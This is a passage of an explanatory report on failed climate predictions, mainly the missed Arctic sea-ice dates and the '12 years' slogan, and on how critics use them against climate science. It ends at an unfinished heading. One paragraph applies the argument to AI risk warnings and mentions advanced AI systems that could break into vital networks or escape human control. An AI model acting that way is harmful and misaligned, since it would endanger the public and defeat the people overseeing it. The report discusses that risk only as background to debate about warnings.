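# Failed climate predictions, their use against climate science, and what they mean for AI warnings

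## What is a failed-prediction attack?

A failed-prediction attack is an argument that people should disbelieve a field because a named prediction linked to it did not come true. Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Donald Trump, made one against climate science in *Al Gore's Inconvenient Lies* (2026). He went through warnings from *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 book by former US vice-president and climate campaigner Al Gore, and noted that Arctic summer sea ice has shrunk a good deal but not disappeared. He then extended his criticism to the United Nations and other "alarm groups", who he said always err in the same direction, and to the trillions of dollars that governments have spent on climate policy.

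Written out in full, the argument has five steps, and each needs something to be true:

1. A person predicted that an event would happen by a certain date. (The quotation has to keep the speaker's own date, odds and conditions.)
2. The event did not happen. (The date has to have passed, and the event has to be the one the speaker described.)
3. The person speaks for the field. (Other experts have to have shared the prediction, or at least accepted the person as their voice.)
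4. The field's other warnings are therefore unreliable. (The miss has to be typical of the field's forecasts, and the other warnings have to rest on similar methods or judgement.)
5. Governments and the public can therefore ignore its policy advice. (The advice has to depend on those warnings and have no other support.)

Critics are usually right that the predicted event did not happen. The Arctic Ocean, for example, still has ice in September. Critics tend to go wrong in how they word the prediction, whom they quote, which examples they choose, or what they infer from the failed prediction about the claim now in dispute.

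### Where the argument can fail

Small changes of wording can make a prediction look failed when it was hedged or its date has not yet passed. Moore's list has Gore claiming that "Arctic ice will disappear", with no date. Putterman (2021) reports in *Fact-checking claims that Al Gore said all Arctic ice will be gone* that Gore, in the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, cited studies putting the loss of summer ice 50 to 70 years away, which means 2056 at the earliest. Gore gave much nearer dates in later speeches. A Facebook post that Putterman checked had him saying in 2009 that the North Pole "will be ice-free" in summer by 2013, when he had cited a 75% chance within five to seven years. She still rated the post Mostly True, which seems fair because it overstated Gore's certainty and changed the date but did not invent the warning.

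Donald Trump stretched the claim further in a 2018 interview quoted by Axios (2018), saying that "the ice caps" were "going to be gone by now" but were instead setting records. Gore had spoken mainly of Arctic sea ice in summer, as the fact-checking site Snopes pointed out about a similar version of the claim. He never said that both poles would lose their ice all year round. Trump was also wrong about the outcome, and Greenberg (2018), in *Donald Trump gets polar ice trend backwards*, gave his statement the lowest rating on PolitiFact's scale.

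It also matters whom the speaker represents. In *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2025) complained that contrarians treat Gore and the scientific community as the same. He says that from the start, almost everyone in the field doubted the calculations behind the early dates for the loss of Arctic ice. This is the recollection of one scientist in the field under attack, but there is also a more formal check.

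A critic who wants to attribute a prediction to climate science as a whole can check whether it appears in an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member countries. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the panel does no research of its own. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess the published literature and state their certainty about each finding in a defined vocabulary, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. Schmidt says this kind of joint assessment arose because individual scientists hold a wide range of views and the public needs something more balanced than any one of them. The panel describes its work as policy-relevant but does not tell governments what to do, so the "policy advice" that the attack is ultimately used to dismiss often comes from somebody else, such as a campaign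 group or a political party.

The examples may also come from a biased sample. The *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline*, on the blog Watts Up With That?, lists failed predictions. Every entry in such a list can be accurate, but the list can't give a failure rate because it leaves out the successes. Forty misses would be a terrible record out of fifty forecasts but a good one out of four thousand. Moore's remark that the errors always go in the same direction is more serious, because that pattern in a complete record would suggest bias and not just bad luck. But a list of alarming forecasts that failed can only show errors in the alarming direction. Schmidt concedes that the standard climate models of the 2000s erred in the other direction on Arctic ice, underestimating how fast it was disappearing.

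Finally, a failed prediction may have little bearing on the claim at issue. Arctic sea ice has declined by an average of 12.6% a decade since 1980, according to Nguyen (2023), in *Chart on Arctic sea ice extent has no bearing on Al Gore*. Someone can be badly wrong about when the ice will disappear but right that it is shrinking and about why. Carney (2026), in *The climate doomsayers promised a hell that never arose*, counters that the forecasts of doom were always what mattered, not the temperature rise. He has a point where campaigners asked people to make sacrifices because of a specific calamity, since the calamity is then the claim at issue. His argument is much weaker against someone whose case for cutting emissions rests on the measured trend.

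### When it succeeds

A failed-prediction attack can still be a reasonable argument. When a forecaster is repeatedly and confidently wrong, people have reason to discount that forecaster's next prediction. If the field treats the forecaster as an authority, they also have reason to trust the field somewhat less.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the standard example. Defant (2026) recounts in *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism* that Ehrlich predicted in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In 1970 Ehrlich told a television audience that the planet's capacity to sustain humanity would break down within about 15 years. Instead, food production grew faster than population because of the new crop varieties and farming methods of the Green Revolution. Even so, Ehrlich said in a 2015 documentary that a rewritten book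 would be "even more apocalyptic".

Ehrlich made these predictions in his own words and without hedging, their dates have long passed, and they were wrong about his central claim that population growth would outrun the food supply. A reader in 1990 was right to trust his next famine forecast less. That distrust should extend to other people who used the same reasoning, such as William and Paul Paddock, whose 1967 book *Famine—1975!* failed in the same way. It should not extend to a physicist calculating how much carbon dioxide warms the air, unless someone can show that the physicist shares Ehrlich's method or his habits of judgement.

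### Predictions, projections, scenarios and action deadlines

Much of the dispute over old climate statements is about what kind of statement they were. In this report, a prediction is a statement that something will happen, or has a stated chance of happening, by a given time. The IPCC's *Glossary* distinguishes it from a projection, which calculates what would happen if emissions or other inputs followed a stated path. The assumed path is called a scenario, and the IPCC says scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". An action deadline is a date by which people must act to meet a goal.

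| Term | Example | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | There is a 75% chance that the summer ice will vanish within seven years. | Seven years pass and the ice is still there (though one miss does not refute a 75% claim). |
| Projection | If emissions follow a very high path, the world will warm by more than 4°C by 2100. | Emissions follow that path and the warming does not. |
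| Scenario | Emissions stay very high throughout the century. | Nothing, strictly. An assumption can be implausible, but it forecasts nothing. |
| Action deadline | Halve emissions by 2030 to keep a fair chance of staying below 1.5°C. | Emissions stay high past 2030 and the goal turns out to be no harder to reach. |

People confuse an action deadline with the date of a catastrophe more readily than they confuse the others, as happened with the "12 years" slogan. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to an October 2018 IPCC report, which estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate, or 12 to 34 years from 2018. Headline writers turned the near end of that range into a deadline for avoiding catastrophe. By 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez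 was saying that "the world is gonna end in 12 years" without action on climate change (quoted in Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?*, 2019).

Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, objected to the slogan under either reading. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, Allen (2019) explains that the best estimate for reaching 1.5°C was around 2040, and that the IPCC had not said disaster begins beyond that point. In the report's scenarios with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, emissions fall by about half by 2030. Missing that mark would leave more carbon dioxide to clean up later, but it would not end the world. Allen wondered what the striking teenagers of 2019 would think when 2030 felt nothing like Armageddon.

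Asayama and colleagues also worried that if 2030 passed without obvious catastrophe, it would invite the charge of crying wolf. They added that most climate scientists regarded the slogan as misleading, but that these scientists and the IPCC had largely kept silent about it and so appeared to endorse it. Their silence complicates any defence that depends on who speaks for the field.

Internal variability is the climate's natural movement around its long-term trend. Because of it, a single summer or even a run of years can be a poor guide to what comes next. Schmidt thinks that the people who forecast an early end to Arctic summer ice gave too much weight to these short-term changes. Someone who takes a few flat years as proof that a trend has stopped makes the same mistake in the opposite direction.

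### Contrarians and other critics

A climate contrarian is someone who publicly rejects mainstream findings on the cause, scale or danger of global warming. The Heartland Institute, a conservative US think tank, is a prominent promoter of such views, and some people in government listen to them. In April 2026 Lee Zeldin, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, told a Heartland conference to "celebrate vindication" (CBS News, *EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin tells climate skeptics to "celebrate vindication"*). He had repealed the 2009 finding that was the legal basis for federal climate rules.

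A person can criticise exaggeration without being a contrarian. Allen supports the school strikes and calls climate change a "festering injustice", but he attacked the slogan because he thought it was wrong and liable to backfire. He also said this puts scientists in a difficult position, because opponents use any such criticism to dismiss the whole subject.

### False alarms before a growing danger

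Careful people give some warnings that don't come true. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, with the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that 100 mg might kill, and three good outcomes at low doses were weak evidence about a higher one.

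Alexander also works out how little a person's beliefs should change when no disaster happens. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step, a rival theory gives none, and an observer starts out thinking the two theories are equally likely. The chance of getting through three steps safely is 0.98³, or about 94%, under the first theory and 100% under the second. After three safe steps, the observer's belief in the first theory should therefore fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

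The more confident a prediction is, the more its failure counts against the theory behind it. Suppose a theory gives a 75% chance of an ice-free summer within seven years, the figure Gore cited, and a rival that seems equally likely at the start gives no chance. One miss lowers the first theory's probability from 50% to 20%, and three independent misses of that kind would lower it to about 1.5%.

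The same arithmetic implies that, at 2% a step, 146 quiet steps must pass before belief in the dangerous theory drops below 5%. This is a problem for the argument, because a person who always puts the odds low can go on warning almost indefinitely, and nobody can score a person who never gives odds. Alexander sees part of the problem. He imagines a Penny Panic who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. He denies her the doctor's excuse, because some dose of any drug is bound to be toxic, while the danger she warns of does not rise with each election until it becomes certain.

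That distinction is reasonable, but it often doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides often disagree about whether a danger really does grow towards certainty. Summer ice loss in a warming Arctic fits the pattern well, but it is harder to say whether the collapse of civilisation does. The argument also doesn't protect a confident claim with a date on it. Ice remaining in September 2013 disproves "the ice will be gone by 2013", though it wouldn't disprove "the ice might go this summer".

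Alexander counts AI among the growing dangers. AI risk advocates are the researchers, officials and campaigners who publicly warn of severe harm from advanced AI. They fear systems that could break into vital computer networks, help terrorists mount attacks or escape human control. Alexander was answering critics who argued that earlier systems had proved harmless and that this discredited the worry. Such critics have a familiar precedent in climate, where prominent people put dates on a danger and asked for costly policies to avert it, and some of the dates then passed without the predicted harm.

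## What was predicted about Arctic sea ice, and what happened?

The best-known climate predictions to miss their dates were about Arctic sea ice. The ice spreads every winter and shrinks every summer, reaching its minimum in September. Since 1979, satellites have measured its extent, the area of ocean with at least 15% ice cover. Its volume also depends on thickness, which nobody can observe continuously across the whole ocean, so researchers estimate volume with models. By convention, the Arctic is ice-free when less than one million square kilometres of ice remain, because some ice would linger along the coasts.

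Arctic sea ice used to cover about 7.5 million square kilometres in September, according to the climate scientist Ed Hawkins's blog, Climate Lab Book (2016). In September 2007 it shrank to little more than four million. Verity (2012), in *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice-free?*, recalls that this was far below what scientists had expected. Before that summer, the IPCC had projected that, in the worst case, summers would become ice-free at the end of the century. Mark Serreze of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) suggested that the ice had entered a "death spiral". The standard models seemed to underestimate how fast the ice was melting, and a few researchers tried other ways of predicting when the summer ice would disappear.

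### Who gave which dates

Wieslaw Maslowski, who ran a detailed ice model at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California, gave the most dramatic date. According to a BBC report quoted by Snopes, he indicated at an American Geophysical Union meeting in December 2007 that Arctic waters could be ice-free in summer within five or six years, which meant 2012 or 2013. The BBC added that his group was well known for producing earlier dates than other teams.

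Al Gore publicised the forecast a few days before the talk. In his Nobel Peace Prize speech on 10 December 2007, he said that one study estimated the summer ice could be gone in less than 22 years. Another, which US Navy researchers were about to present, warned that this could happen "in as little as 7 years". Gavin Schmidt calls this truthful reporting, and thinks the 22-year figure came from a commentary that guessed at about 2030. Gore's figure of seven years was also slightly more cautious than the BBC's five or six.

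He was less careful in Germany in December 2008, when he said the entire north polar ice cap "may well be completely gone in 5 years". He does not mention summer in the video that Snopes found, though he may have done so before the recording began.

In August 2009, John Kerry, then a US senator and later US climate envoy, wrote that scientists projected an ice-free Arctic in the summer of 2013. He stressed that this was four years away, not in 2050. The date came from Maslowski, but Kerry presented it as the view of scientists in general and left out the "could".

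In a speech at the Copenhagen climate conference on 14 December 2009, Gore said there was a 75% chance of an ice-free Arctic summer within five to seven years, which meant by 2014 to 2016. He attributed the figure to some of Maslowski's models. Maslowski objected in *The Times* of London that he "would never try to estimate likelihood at anything as exact as this". Gore's office replied that Maslowski had given 75% as a "ballpark figure" in a conversation several years earlier.

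They also disagreed about how much ice would remain. Fabius Maximus' *5 years later*, a blog post critical of climate activists, reproduces a *Times* report in which Maslowski expected the Arctic to be nearly ice-free, with some ice surviving beyond 2020. Gore's office conceded that he "misspoke" and had meant nearly ice-free. Gore had therefore misstated what his source told him, regardless of what the ice did later.

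In 2011 Maslowski changed his predicted date, telling the BBC that he expected ice-free summers by 2016, plus or minus three years. He repeated that range, which ended in 2019, in a 2012 review article.

Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice specialist at Cambridge University, was the most persistent in predicting that the ice would disappear early. A reader of Climate Lab Book collected his statements to the press, which became firmer over time. In December 2007 Wadhams said the ice might not disappear as early as 2013 but would do so much earlier than 2040. By August 2012 he said it would "be all gone by 2015". In August 2014 he still thought it very likely that less than one million square kilometres would remain in mid-September 2015.

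In June 2015 he also sent a forecast to a project that collects sea-ice predictions from research groups around the world. He predicted 0.98 million square kilometres of ice for that September, and the actual figure was 4.6 million. In August 2016 he told a newspaper that the summer ice would go "next year or the year after that" (2017 or 2018). This time he explained that he meant the ice in the central Arctic, so that a ship could cross the North Pole. That is a different event from ice in the Arctic as a whole falling below one million square kilometres, but it hadn't happened by the end of 2018 either.

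The Harvard professor James Anderson made a similar forecast in 2018. According to Human Progress, a website that argues against environmental pessimism, he put the chance of any permanent ice remaining in the Arctic by 2022 at "essentially zero". Permanent ice normally means ice that lasts through the summer, and there was still plenty of it after 2022.

### How Maslowski and Wadhams got their dates

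Only part of Maslowski's forecast came from a model, though the BBC attributed it to the "latest modelling studies". He used a model to estimate how much ice there had been in past years, then drew a straight line through those estimates and extended it to see when it came close to zero. According to a caption to his graph, reproduced in a comment under the Fabius Maximus post, he fitted the trend to the years 1995 to 2007, and extending it gave a nearly ice-free autumn between 2011 and 2016. He also allowed for an unknown small amount of ice that would survive beyond that time.

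Wadhams and a campaign group, the Arctic Methane Emergency Group, used estimates of ice thickness and volume from the Pan-Arctic Ice Ocean Modeling and Assimilation System (PIOMAS), a University of Washington computer model that combines weather data with satellite observations of the ice. They fitted an exponential curve to these estimates. Loss on such a curve gets faster every year, so it reached zero sooner than a straight line would have. Neither method calculated how the ice would respond to future sunlight, air temperature or ocean heat. At a Royal Society workshop in 2014, Schmidt asked Wadhams whether his extrapolation had any physical basis, and the answer was no.

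One reason to extrapolate the trend in ice volume was that the standard models projected too slow a decline. Another was that volume reflects thinning, which extent does not. The university's Polar Science Center, which runs PIOMAS, describes volume as more directly tied than extent to the forces that drive the climate. The problem was extending the trend far beyond the data.

The projected date for the September ice to run out depends heavily on the trend line used. *Latest PIOMAS Volume update* (gerontocrat, oren and Wipneus, 2021), written by members of an online sea-ice forum, gives the volume on 15 January 2021 as 15,557 cubic kilometres, up 11,528 from the September 2020 minimum, which was therefore 4,029. Polar Science Center's *PIOMAS Arctic Sea Ice Volume Reanalysis* puts the long-term loss at about 2,800 cubic kilometres a decade, or 280 a year. By a rough calculation, the September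 ice would last about 14.4 more years at that rate (4,029 ÷ 280) and run out in 2035.

The same page gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 100 cubic kilometres a year. It also reports that PIOMAS had estimated the loss at 360 cubic kilometres a year before its developers improved the model in 2011. Each of these rates gives a different date.

| Trend extended | Loss per year (cubic km) | Year the volume reaches zero |
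|---|---|---|
| Maslowski's model, 1995–2007 | – | 2011–2016 (nearly zero) |
| PIOMAS since 1979, fastest likely loss | 380 | 2031 |
| PIOMAS since 1979, earlier version | 360 | 2032 |
| PIOMAS since 1979, current version | 280 | 2035 |
| PIOMAS since 1979, slowest likely loss | 180 | 2043 |
| PIOMAS, the last 15 Februaries | close to 0 | No date |

These dates are only illustrations, since the PIOMAS trends cover all months and the calculation starts from a single September. But they show that the method is weak because its result depends on the period chosen. Thirteen years of rapid loss put the end of the ice within a decade, the longer record puts it in the 2030s or 2040s, and the last 15 years give no date.

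The starting point of a projection affects the predicted date of zero ice almost as much as the slope does. In January 2017 the ice volume was 2,200 cubic kilometres below its long-term trend, which the forum members equate to eight years of ordinary loss. Extending the usual slope from that month would have given a date for zero ice eight years earlier than extending it from the trend line. By January 2021 the ice had made up more than half of that shortfall.

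Schmidt points out that the same methods gave vastly different dates when applied to extent. In *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, the climate specialist Rick Thoman (2026) reports that the typical minimum extent has fallen 34% since the early 1980s. A minimum of 4.6 million square kilometres today would therefore have been about 7 million then, a loss of 2.4 million in some 44 years. At that pace the Arctic would not become ice-free until about 2090. The volume and extent trends cannot both continue in a straight line, because the first would leave no ice in 2035 and the second would still leave four million square kilometres.

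In a 2013 review that Snopes quotes, James Overland and Muyin Wang compared three ways of predicting when the Arctic would have its first ice-free summer. Extending the trend in ice volume gave a date of about 2020, assuming several more sudden losses like those in 2007 and 2012 gave about 2030, and climate models gave about 2040. Overland and Wang wouldn't choose between the methods, because each had strengths and weaknesses. The earliest date has since passed without an ice-free summer.

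### Why the ice lasted longer

The first reason is that the ice grows back. From 1979 to 2010, an average of 16,400 cubic kilometres melted between April and September each year, and most of it froze again in winter. The long-term loss is the difference between the two, 280 cubic kilometres a year, which is less than 2% of the summer melt. A modest change in either melting or freezing can therefore greatly speed up the loss or stop it for a while.

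Winter growth also partly offsets the loss of ice, because thin ice insulates the sea less from the cold air and so thickens faster than thick ice. Ice volume rose from a minimum of 4,029 cubic kilometres in September 2020 to 17,634 by the end of January 2021. Fitting a straight line to September volumes leaves out this recovery, and fitting an accelerating curve in effect means assuming that it weakens every year.

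Much of the earlier decline came from the loss of ice that had built up over several years. ICCI's *Multi-year Arctic Sea Ice Declines to Near-record Low* reports that the Arctic has lost more than 95% of its thick multi-year ice since 1985. A loss that large cannot recur, because little of this ice remains, mainly near the pole and north of Greenland, where the air is coldest and the melt season shortest. Climate.us' *Arctic sea ice 2026 summer minimum extent tied for 10th lowest* (2026) suggests that this loss has brought the Arctic into a "new normal", in which one winter's growth roughly balances the next summer's melt.

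Ice loss also depends on location. Thoman explains that the ice in the southern parts of the Arctic now mostly melts by early September. The remaining ice is largely north of 76°N, where strong sunshine lasts for a much shorter part of the summer. The ice that was easiest to melt melted first, so the pace of that loss was a poor guide to how quickly the rest would melt.

Thin ice also melts more easily in a warm summer, and in 2012 some experts thought this effect was more important. Serreze said the ice was so thin and weak that "it doesn't matter how the winds blow". But the weather still mattered a good deal, and conditions in the summer of 2013 preserved much more ice.

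Such swings are part of the climate's internal variability. In a 2016 paper described on Climate Lab Book, Alexandra Jahn and colleagues found that internal variability alone spreads the possible dates of the first ice-free summer over about 20 years. Even with a perfect model and full knowledge of future emissions, no one could predict the exact year. Maslowski's margin of three years either way was therefore much too narrow, regardless of the date he centered it on.

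In March 2026, Arctic winter ice peaked at 14.29 million square kilometres, tying the lowest maximum on record, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again* (2026). Global temperatures from June to August were at or near record highs. But NSIDC's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026) describes a cool and stormy summer over the Arctic Ocean, and the September minimum was not close to a record low.

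### How much ice is left

The lowest September average on record is still that of 2012, when the ice covered 3.6 million square kilometres. It fell to about 3.4 million on its lowest day that year. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) reports a 2026 minimum of 4.60 million, reached on 12 September. The 2025 minimum was the same size, and the two tie with 2008 and 2010 for tenth lowest. All these figures are several times the ice-free threshold.

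One reader of the Fabius Maximus post defended Maslowski by arguing that he had meant an 80% loss of ice volume, and that the 76% loss in 2012 had nearly proved him right. The blogger replied that the reader had no source for that definition. The 76% figure is plausible, since *Arctic sea ice delusions strike the Mail on Sunday and Telegraph* (dana1981, 2013) gives a loss of 75% over three decades. But the volume rose again after 2012, so the reader's argument supports a forecast of one very bad summer, not of a lasting change.

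The decline since the 1980s is nevertheless large. The 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all came in the last 20 years. Thoman notes that the unremarkable 2026 minimum was nearly 15% below the minimum in any year before 2007. In *‘Concerning’ low sea ice persists as Antarctic hits third-lowest winter peak* (Tandon, 2026), the polar scientist Lettie Roach says that human-caused warming has made the region "fundamentally different compared to a few decades ago".

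But most of that loss had happened by 2007. Thoman finds no significant trend in the minimum since then, and in 15 of those 20 years it was between 4.1 and 4.8 million square kilometres. The Met Office (2025) calculated that the September 2025 average was 0.81 million square kilometres above the long-term trend line. Contrarians who mention this pause are reporting a real feature of the data. Part of it comes from starting the count in 2007, an extreme year, but two decades is too long to attribute to a few unusual summers.

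Researchers are still debating the cause. Mark England, Lorenzo Polvani and colleagues reported in 2025 that climate models quite often produce such pauses while greenhouse gases keep rising. They concluded that natural variation had probably offset much of the ice loss from human-caused warming, and that the pause could last for several more years. If so, the decline should resume, perhaps quickly, when natural variation reverses. A second, compatible explanation is the geography of the remaining ice.

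Sea ice volume has also become harder to track. In March 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped producing a weather dataset that PIOMAS relied on, and the Polar Science Center suspended PIOMAS updates. The center's scientists said they did not know whether they could afford to build a replacement.

### When could the first ice-free September come?

Expert assessments still expect an ice-free September. In 2021 the IPCC judged it likely that the Arctic would be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050, under every emissions scenario it considered. In a 2024 review, Jahn and colleagues wrote that the first such month could come as early as the 2020s or 2030s and would probably come by 2050. Some Septembers after that could still have ice. Reliably ice-free summers come later and depend more on emissions.

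The IPCC has moved its dates for an ice-free Arctic earlier over the years, though its reports don't all describe quite the same event. In 2007 its worst case was the end of the century. In 2013 it expected the Arctic to be reliably ice-free by mid-century if emissions were high, and in 2021 it expected a first ice-free September by then even if emissions were low. Wadhams moved his date later, from 2015 to 2017 or 2018. The IPCC was too relaxed about the ice in 2007, but Maslowski and Wadhams were far too alarmed.

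Expert opinion also varied widely at the time. After the record low of 2012, Verity collected several experts' estimates of when the summer ice would thaw. Ted Scambos of the NSIDC suggested 2030, give or take a decade. The head of an Arctic monitoring programme said most models pointed to 30 or 40 years, though a few gave 2015 as an extreme. Verity thought the best summary of the science was a Reuters headline saying the ice might thaw by 2015 "or linger for decades", which leaves critics very little to attack later.

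### How the press retold the predictions

In December 2007 the BBC ran its report of Maslowski's talk under the headline "Arctic summers ice-free 'by 2013'", leaving out the "could" used in the article. In 2013 that article became the standard example of a failed sea ice prediction.

In September 2013 the *Mail on Sunday* and the *Telegraph* both cited the forecast for 2013 in stories about a recovery, reporting that the ice in August covered 60% more area than a year earlier. dana1981 thought the figure was exaggerated, and beside the point because 2012 had set a record low by a wide margin. An extreme year is usually followed by a less extreme one, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. Hawkins had reported in 2012 that about 80% of some 100 scientists at an Arctic conference expected more ice the following year. The newspapers were right that the forecast had failed, but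 wrong to treat one year's rebound as a change in the trend.

Gore's version spread most widely in 2014 and 2015, according to Snopes. The dates he had given were arriving, and the Arctic had somewhat more ice than in the years just before. A 2014 *Mail* headline referred to "Al Gore's prediction it would be ICE-FREE by now", but the article below it correctly quoted him as saying "could", as a reader of Climate Lab Book noticed.

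In October 2016 the *Telegraph* reported that experts had wrongly predicted that the Arctic ice would melt entirely by that September. The experts it named, Wadhams and Maslowski, had between them made such forecasts, but a reader who saw only the headline would have thought this was the view of the field. Of the 40 groups that submitted forecasts to the sea-ice prediction project that summer, none expected even a record low.

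| Original statement | Later version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maslowski, 2007: summers could be ice-free in five or six years | BBC headline, 2007: ice-free "by 2013" | The "could" disappeared |
| The same forecast | Kerry, 2009: scientists project an ice-free summer in 2013 | One research group became "scientists", and "could" became "will" |
| Gore, 2007: two studies suggest the ice could go in 22 years or in seven | *Mail*, 2014: Gore predicted it "would be ICE-FREE by now" | Gore became the forecaster, "could" became "would", and the later date disappeared |
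| Wadhams and Maslowski: ice-free by about 2015 or 2016 | *Telegraph*, 2016: experts said it would melt entirely by September | Two named scientists became "experts" |
| Wadhams, 2016: the central Arctic will be ice-free in 2017 or 2018 | Human Progress, 2022: by 2016 or 2017 | The deadline moved a year earlier |

Supporters and opponents of climate action both dropped the doubt from the forecast. Supporters did so before the predicted date, which made the warning stronger, and opponents did so afterwards, which made the failure look worse. Kerry had stated the forecast as a certainty before the *Mail* published its headline.

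The article in Human Progress is one of the more careful recent uses of the record. It accepts that the ice is shrinking and thinning, and calls Wadhams's polar research invaluable. But it repeats the mistake in the original press coverage by saying that Maslowski based his 2013 date on "state-of-the-art modeling". This matters for the article's conclusion that people should take the next prediction "with a whole jar of salt". The date came from extending a straight line, so its failure is mainly evidence against that method rather than against advanced models.

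The claim has become looser in everyday political use. Stephen Moore's version, for example, gives no date. Schmidt says people now use such lines to get a laugh on Fox News.

But critics can quote Wadhams accurately. He used the word "will", gave a year, and set a new one after the first prediction failed. Hawkins wrote in 2016 that scientists who get a forecast wrong should acknowledge it and work out why, and that journalists should check a forecaster's record before printing the next date. He worried that false alarms would make it harder to warn about the real risks of a melting Arctic.

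## Which other missed dates do critics cite, and who set them?

Critics usually cite the Arctic dates in longer lists of failed environmental predictions. These lists appear on blogs, in newspaper columns and in political debates, and they overlap heavily because their compilers copy from one another. Many entries go back to the 1960s and 1970s, and some have nothing to do with global warming.

### How compilers choose the entries

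Ronald Bailey, then science correspondent of *Reason* magazine, collected many of the oldest quotations in May 2000 for the 30th anniversary of the first Earth Day, according to FEE's *18 Spectacularly Wrong Prophecies from the First Earth Day* (2016). *The big list of failed climate predictions* (Watts, 2014) republished a much longer list of 107 entries that a reader of the blog *Watts Up With That?* had posted as a comment. That list entered the record of a US House of Representatives hearing in March 2022.

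The reader was answering a question about what scientists and activists had predicted 25 years earlier, but in HotWhopper's *Totally Bat-Shit Crazy* (2014), a blogger who regularly criticises Watts counted only 15 entries that old. More than two dozen entries predict only milder winters or rarer snow, without giving a date. At least a dozen gave dates that were still in the future, such as a forecast that large parts of the Alps would be almost free of snow by 2085. In one entry, Myles Allen, the IPCC author who later attacked the "12 years" slogan, offers advice rather than a prediction, cautioning against irreversible investments based on very detailed local projections.

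Copying also spreads mistakes. Watts's list credits a 1969 warning about rising seas ("Goodbye New York") to a Czech physicist, but Arizona Daily Independent's *A Review of Environmental and Climate Predictions* traces the same words to a memo by Daniel Moynihan, then an adviser to President Nixon. In *Watt's big list of failed global warming predictions*, Jim (2014), a sympathetic blogger, kept only the entries from Watts's list that he considered "clearly and obviously falsified".

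Javier (2017), in *Some Failed Climate Predictions*, was more selective. He included only predictions by academics and senior officials, and gave references. His main rule was that "the prediction must have failed", but he also included predictions that looked unlikely to come true in time, and pairs that contradicted each other. In one pair, the IPCC said in 2001 that milder winters would mean fewer heavy snowstorms, and a White House adviser said in 2014 that extreme cold would become more frequent in the United States. Javier concluded that climate science "usually gets things wrong", which a list of failures alone cannot show. HotWhopper (2017) asked how often sites that publish such lists had also listed the predictions that held up.

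The best-known list is *Wrong Again*, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published in September 2019, on the eve of a global climate strike. The institute thanked the blogger Tony Heller, who had found many of the clippings. Of the 29 entries, 23 cite newspapers, magazines or news agencies, and none cites a research paper as the source of the failed prediction. Seven are about global cooling and five about Arctic ice. The institute said that no apocalyptic prediction had come true by its due date. But the list includes predictions of an ice age by 2070 and a Siberian climate in Britain by 2020, which were not yet due when it was published.

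The list spread quickly. In the syndicated newspaper column *Idiotic Environmental Predictions*, Williams (2019) asked readers how many taxes and restrictions they would have supported at the time to avoid the predicted calamities. The website Watts Up With That? now links to its own timeline of failed predictions from its main menu. The timeline starts in 1960, and the editors were still updating it in December 2026.

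Some critics are stricter about what counts as a forecast. The blogger Fabius Maximus (2018) counts only events predicted for a specific date or a narrow range of dates, and he wants an authoritative source that readers can easily check. This test is sensible, and many of the predictions that critics usually cite fail it. Fabius Maximus exempts the IPCC's physical science and most peer-reviewed research from his complaints about alarmism.

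### Population and famine

One of the oldest dates critics cite comes from a 1960 paper in *Science*, in which three researchers put "doomsday" on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to past population figures. On that curve, the population was roughly inversely proportional to the time left before doomsday, so it doubled each time the remaining time halved and became infinite on the date itself.

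*It's Time. Doomsday Is Tomorrow. Science Magazine* (Rotter, 2026) appeared on Watts Up With That? the day before the predicted doomsday. Rotter noted that the population was about 8.2 billion and that its growth was slowing. No population can become infinite, so the curve had to fail at some point. Rotter thinks the same method is still used in Ehrlich's work and in RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. The comparison fits Peter Wadhams's Arctic forecasts, which also came from extending a curve, better than it fits RCP8.5, which is a scenario rather than a trend line.

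Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast is the clearest miss on any of the lists. Bailey (2004) quotes Ehrlich's statement in *The Population Bomb* that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", which rules out the defence that his warning helped to prevent the famine. According to FEE, he told *Mademoiselle* in April 1970 that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years. Lomborg (2025) points out that India now leads the world in rice exports.

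Ehrlich was a biologist writing for the general public, and none of these forecasts went through peer review. But compilers have also misquoted him. Their lists often say he predicted that four billion people would starve to death in the 1980s, including 65 million Americans. Bailey, a critic of Ehrlich, correctly describes this as a scenario. The Competitive Enterprise Institute also says Ehrlich predicted in 1969 that everyone would "disappear in a cloud of blue steam by 1989", but it omits the sentence's opening condition, "unless we're extremely lucky", which Williams's column includes.

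Ehrlich later called the collapse of civilisation a "near certainty" within decades. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) treats his record as a reason for scepticism but not as proof that he is wrong this time.

### Did scientists agree in the 1970s that the world was cooling?

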